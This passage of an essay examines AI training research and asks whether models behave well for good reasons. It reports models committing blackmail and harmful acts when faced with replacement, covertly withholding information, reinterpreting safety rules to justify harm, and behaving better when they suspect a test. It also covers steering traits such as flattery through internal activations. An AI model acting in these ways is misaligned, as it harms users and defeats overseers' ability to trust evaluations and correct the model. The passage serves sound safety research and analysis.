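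Li and colleagues found something similar with two other models. They trained the models on documents explaining a set of principles, and then on conversations that applied them. In scenarios where a model running a company's email learned that it might be replaced, the rate of harmful conduct fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Neither kind of training alone reduced the rate nearly as much. The documents discussed fear of being shut down and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence, so their subject was close to that of the test.

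A further experiment compared bare rules with two longer versions, one that explained the values behind each rule and one that added more detailed rules. Both longer versions improved conduct. Models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify doing harm. In one model this happened in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with explanations. This is some of the best evidence that explanations don't help only by making the instructions longer.

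These experiments show that training on explained reasons changes conduct more broadly than training on approved behaviour alone, but not that a model acts on the reasons it has learned to give. The "reasons" in the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues are the explanations shown to the user, not a record of what led to the decision. Conversations with thoughtful explanations may also be better in other ways, and a model might learn from them to be cautious whenever a situation looks ethically charged. One could test this by changing the facts. If the engineer had authorised the supposed sabotage as a security drill, a model that relied on the reasons against sabotage would go ahead, while one that was merely cautious would still refuse.

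Li and colleagues say informally that they want a model to do "the right thing for the right reasons". In their cheese experiment, however, the same method spread pro-American values as readily as a liking for affordable things. Explanations in training can make a model's conduct follow from its developers' reasons, but someone still has to make sure those reasons are good. Schaefer raises the same worry about direct moral enhancement, but about governments rather than companies.

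### Changing a trait from the inside

Developers can also alter a model's conduct without giving it any examples or explanations. This is the closest counterpart to a drug. While a model works on a reply, its internal state is a long list of numbers. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues, in research with Anthropic, recorded these numbers while a model gave replies that displayed a certain trait, such as flattering the user, and while it gave replies that did not. Subtracting one average from the other gives a pattern, *v*, that goes with the trait. If *h* is the model's state at some moment, one can replace it with

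*h* + *αv*

and let the model continue from there. A positive *α* makes its replies more flattering and a negative *α* makes them less so. The same method worked for malice and for a tendency to make things up.

This is better evidence about causes than any written explanation, because the researchers changed something inside the model and its conduct changed as a result. But the number *α*, much like *k*, the strength of Frances's sympathy, determines how strong a trait is and not which facts the trait responds to. If the shops found a pattern for generosity and turned it up in Model B, B would offer more refunds but still offer them first to whoever was angriest.

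The effect could be better in a model with a different fault. Suppose a version of Model A checks the receipt but gives in when a customer shouts. Reducing its tendency to please people might make its offers depend on the receipt alone, much as Andrew's treatment left him free to act on what he already knew. So whether steering a trait improves a model's reasons depends on what else its conduct relies on, and we can't tell that from the change in conduct alone. Chen and colleagues found that suppressing a trait in a finished model could also lower its general abilities.

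### Good conduct during a test

Dennis stopped cheating children when a camera went up over his till. A model's good conduct may likewise depend on signs that someone is testing it, in which case tests would be a poor guide to how it behaves when it sees no such signs.

A model can behave well in a test because it was trained on similar cases. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model directly on situations like their blackmail scenario, it did much better in that scenario but not on separate measures of misconduct. They consider such training risky because it makes bad conduct harder to detect without making it much rarer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such situations, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

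Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, although the name has no bearing on whether sabotaging cancer research is wrong. The proposed explanation is that the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. The model's good conduct seems to have depended partly on playing a character called Claude.

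In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, studied more directly how being tested affects models' behaviour. They trained two OpenAI models to consult written principles against covert action, such as secretly withholding information or breaking a rule, before deciding what to do. One model, o3, had its rate of covert action fall from 13% to 0.4% across a range of tests. But the models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that the situation might be a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, the models acted covertly less often if it included a statement that the situation was a test, and more often if it did not.

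This is a good example of how to find out what a decision depends on. The researchers changed a consideration, and the conduct changed. Whether someone is running a test doesn't affect whether it is wrong to hide information from a user, so at least some of the good conduct depended on something morally irrelevant. Not all of it necessarily did, since a model may rely on both the principle and signs of a test, just as the politician at the food bank may care about both hunger and her career. A mention of testing in a model's reasoning also doesn't always explain the decision that follows, because reasoning text can be misleading.

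Developers could make tests look more like ordinary use, so that a model has fewer signs that it is being tested. They could also try to remove those signs from its reasoning, though it might still respond to them without mentioning them. If a model treated every conversation as a possible test, its users would get the same good conduct that Arthur's customers get while he thinks the parents are watching, but the model might behave badly in any conversation that looked unmistakably real.
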